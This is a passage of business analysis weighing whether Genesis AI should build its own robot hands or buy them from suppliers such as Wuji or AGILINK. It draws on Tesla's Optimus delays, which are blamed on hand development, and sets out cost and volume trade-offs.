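Genesis AI's own video supports buying a hand rather than designing one, because the company showed cooking, pipetting and wiring with equipment it already had, without a hand of its own. The Wuji Hand 2 has since removed most of the visible difference between hands on the market and Genesis Hand 1.0. A supplier also learns about wear from all its customers. AGILINK says it has delivered more than 8,000 hands, while Genesis AI was testing only a small number of robots with customers in November.

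Hands are also a common cause of delay. Tesla designs its own, and its chief executive, Elon Musk, has called the hand and forearm harder to develop than the rest of the robot. *Tesla pushes Optimus deliveries to late 2027, says hands still a problem* (Lambert, 2026) reports that hands and durability were among Musk's reasons for the latest postponement. *马斯克承认Optimus V3延期8个月 明年Q4才能规模化量产* (CFi.CN, 2026) reports that in early December he still had no date for unveiling the next Optimus. Tesla has far more engineers than Genesis AI, which had 60 people in May working on a model, a simulator, a glove, a hand and a complete robot.

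On balance, building its own hands makes sense if Genesis AI expects to sell thousands of robots, because the savings and the value of being able to change the design grow with every unit. For a few dozen trial robots, bought hands would be cheaper and probably more reliable. Reduced training data needs could justify building at lower volumes, but only if the company's hand needs much less robot data than a Wuji Hand 2 paired with Wuji's glove. Genesis AI says GENE-26.5 can run robots from other manufacturers, so if its own hands wore out too quickly, the company could return to bought ones and retrain the model for them.
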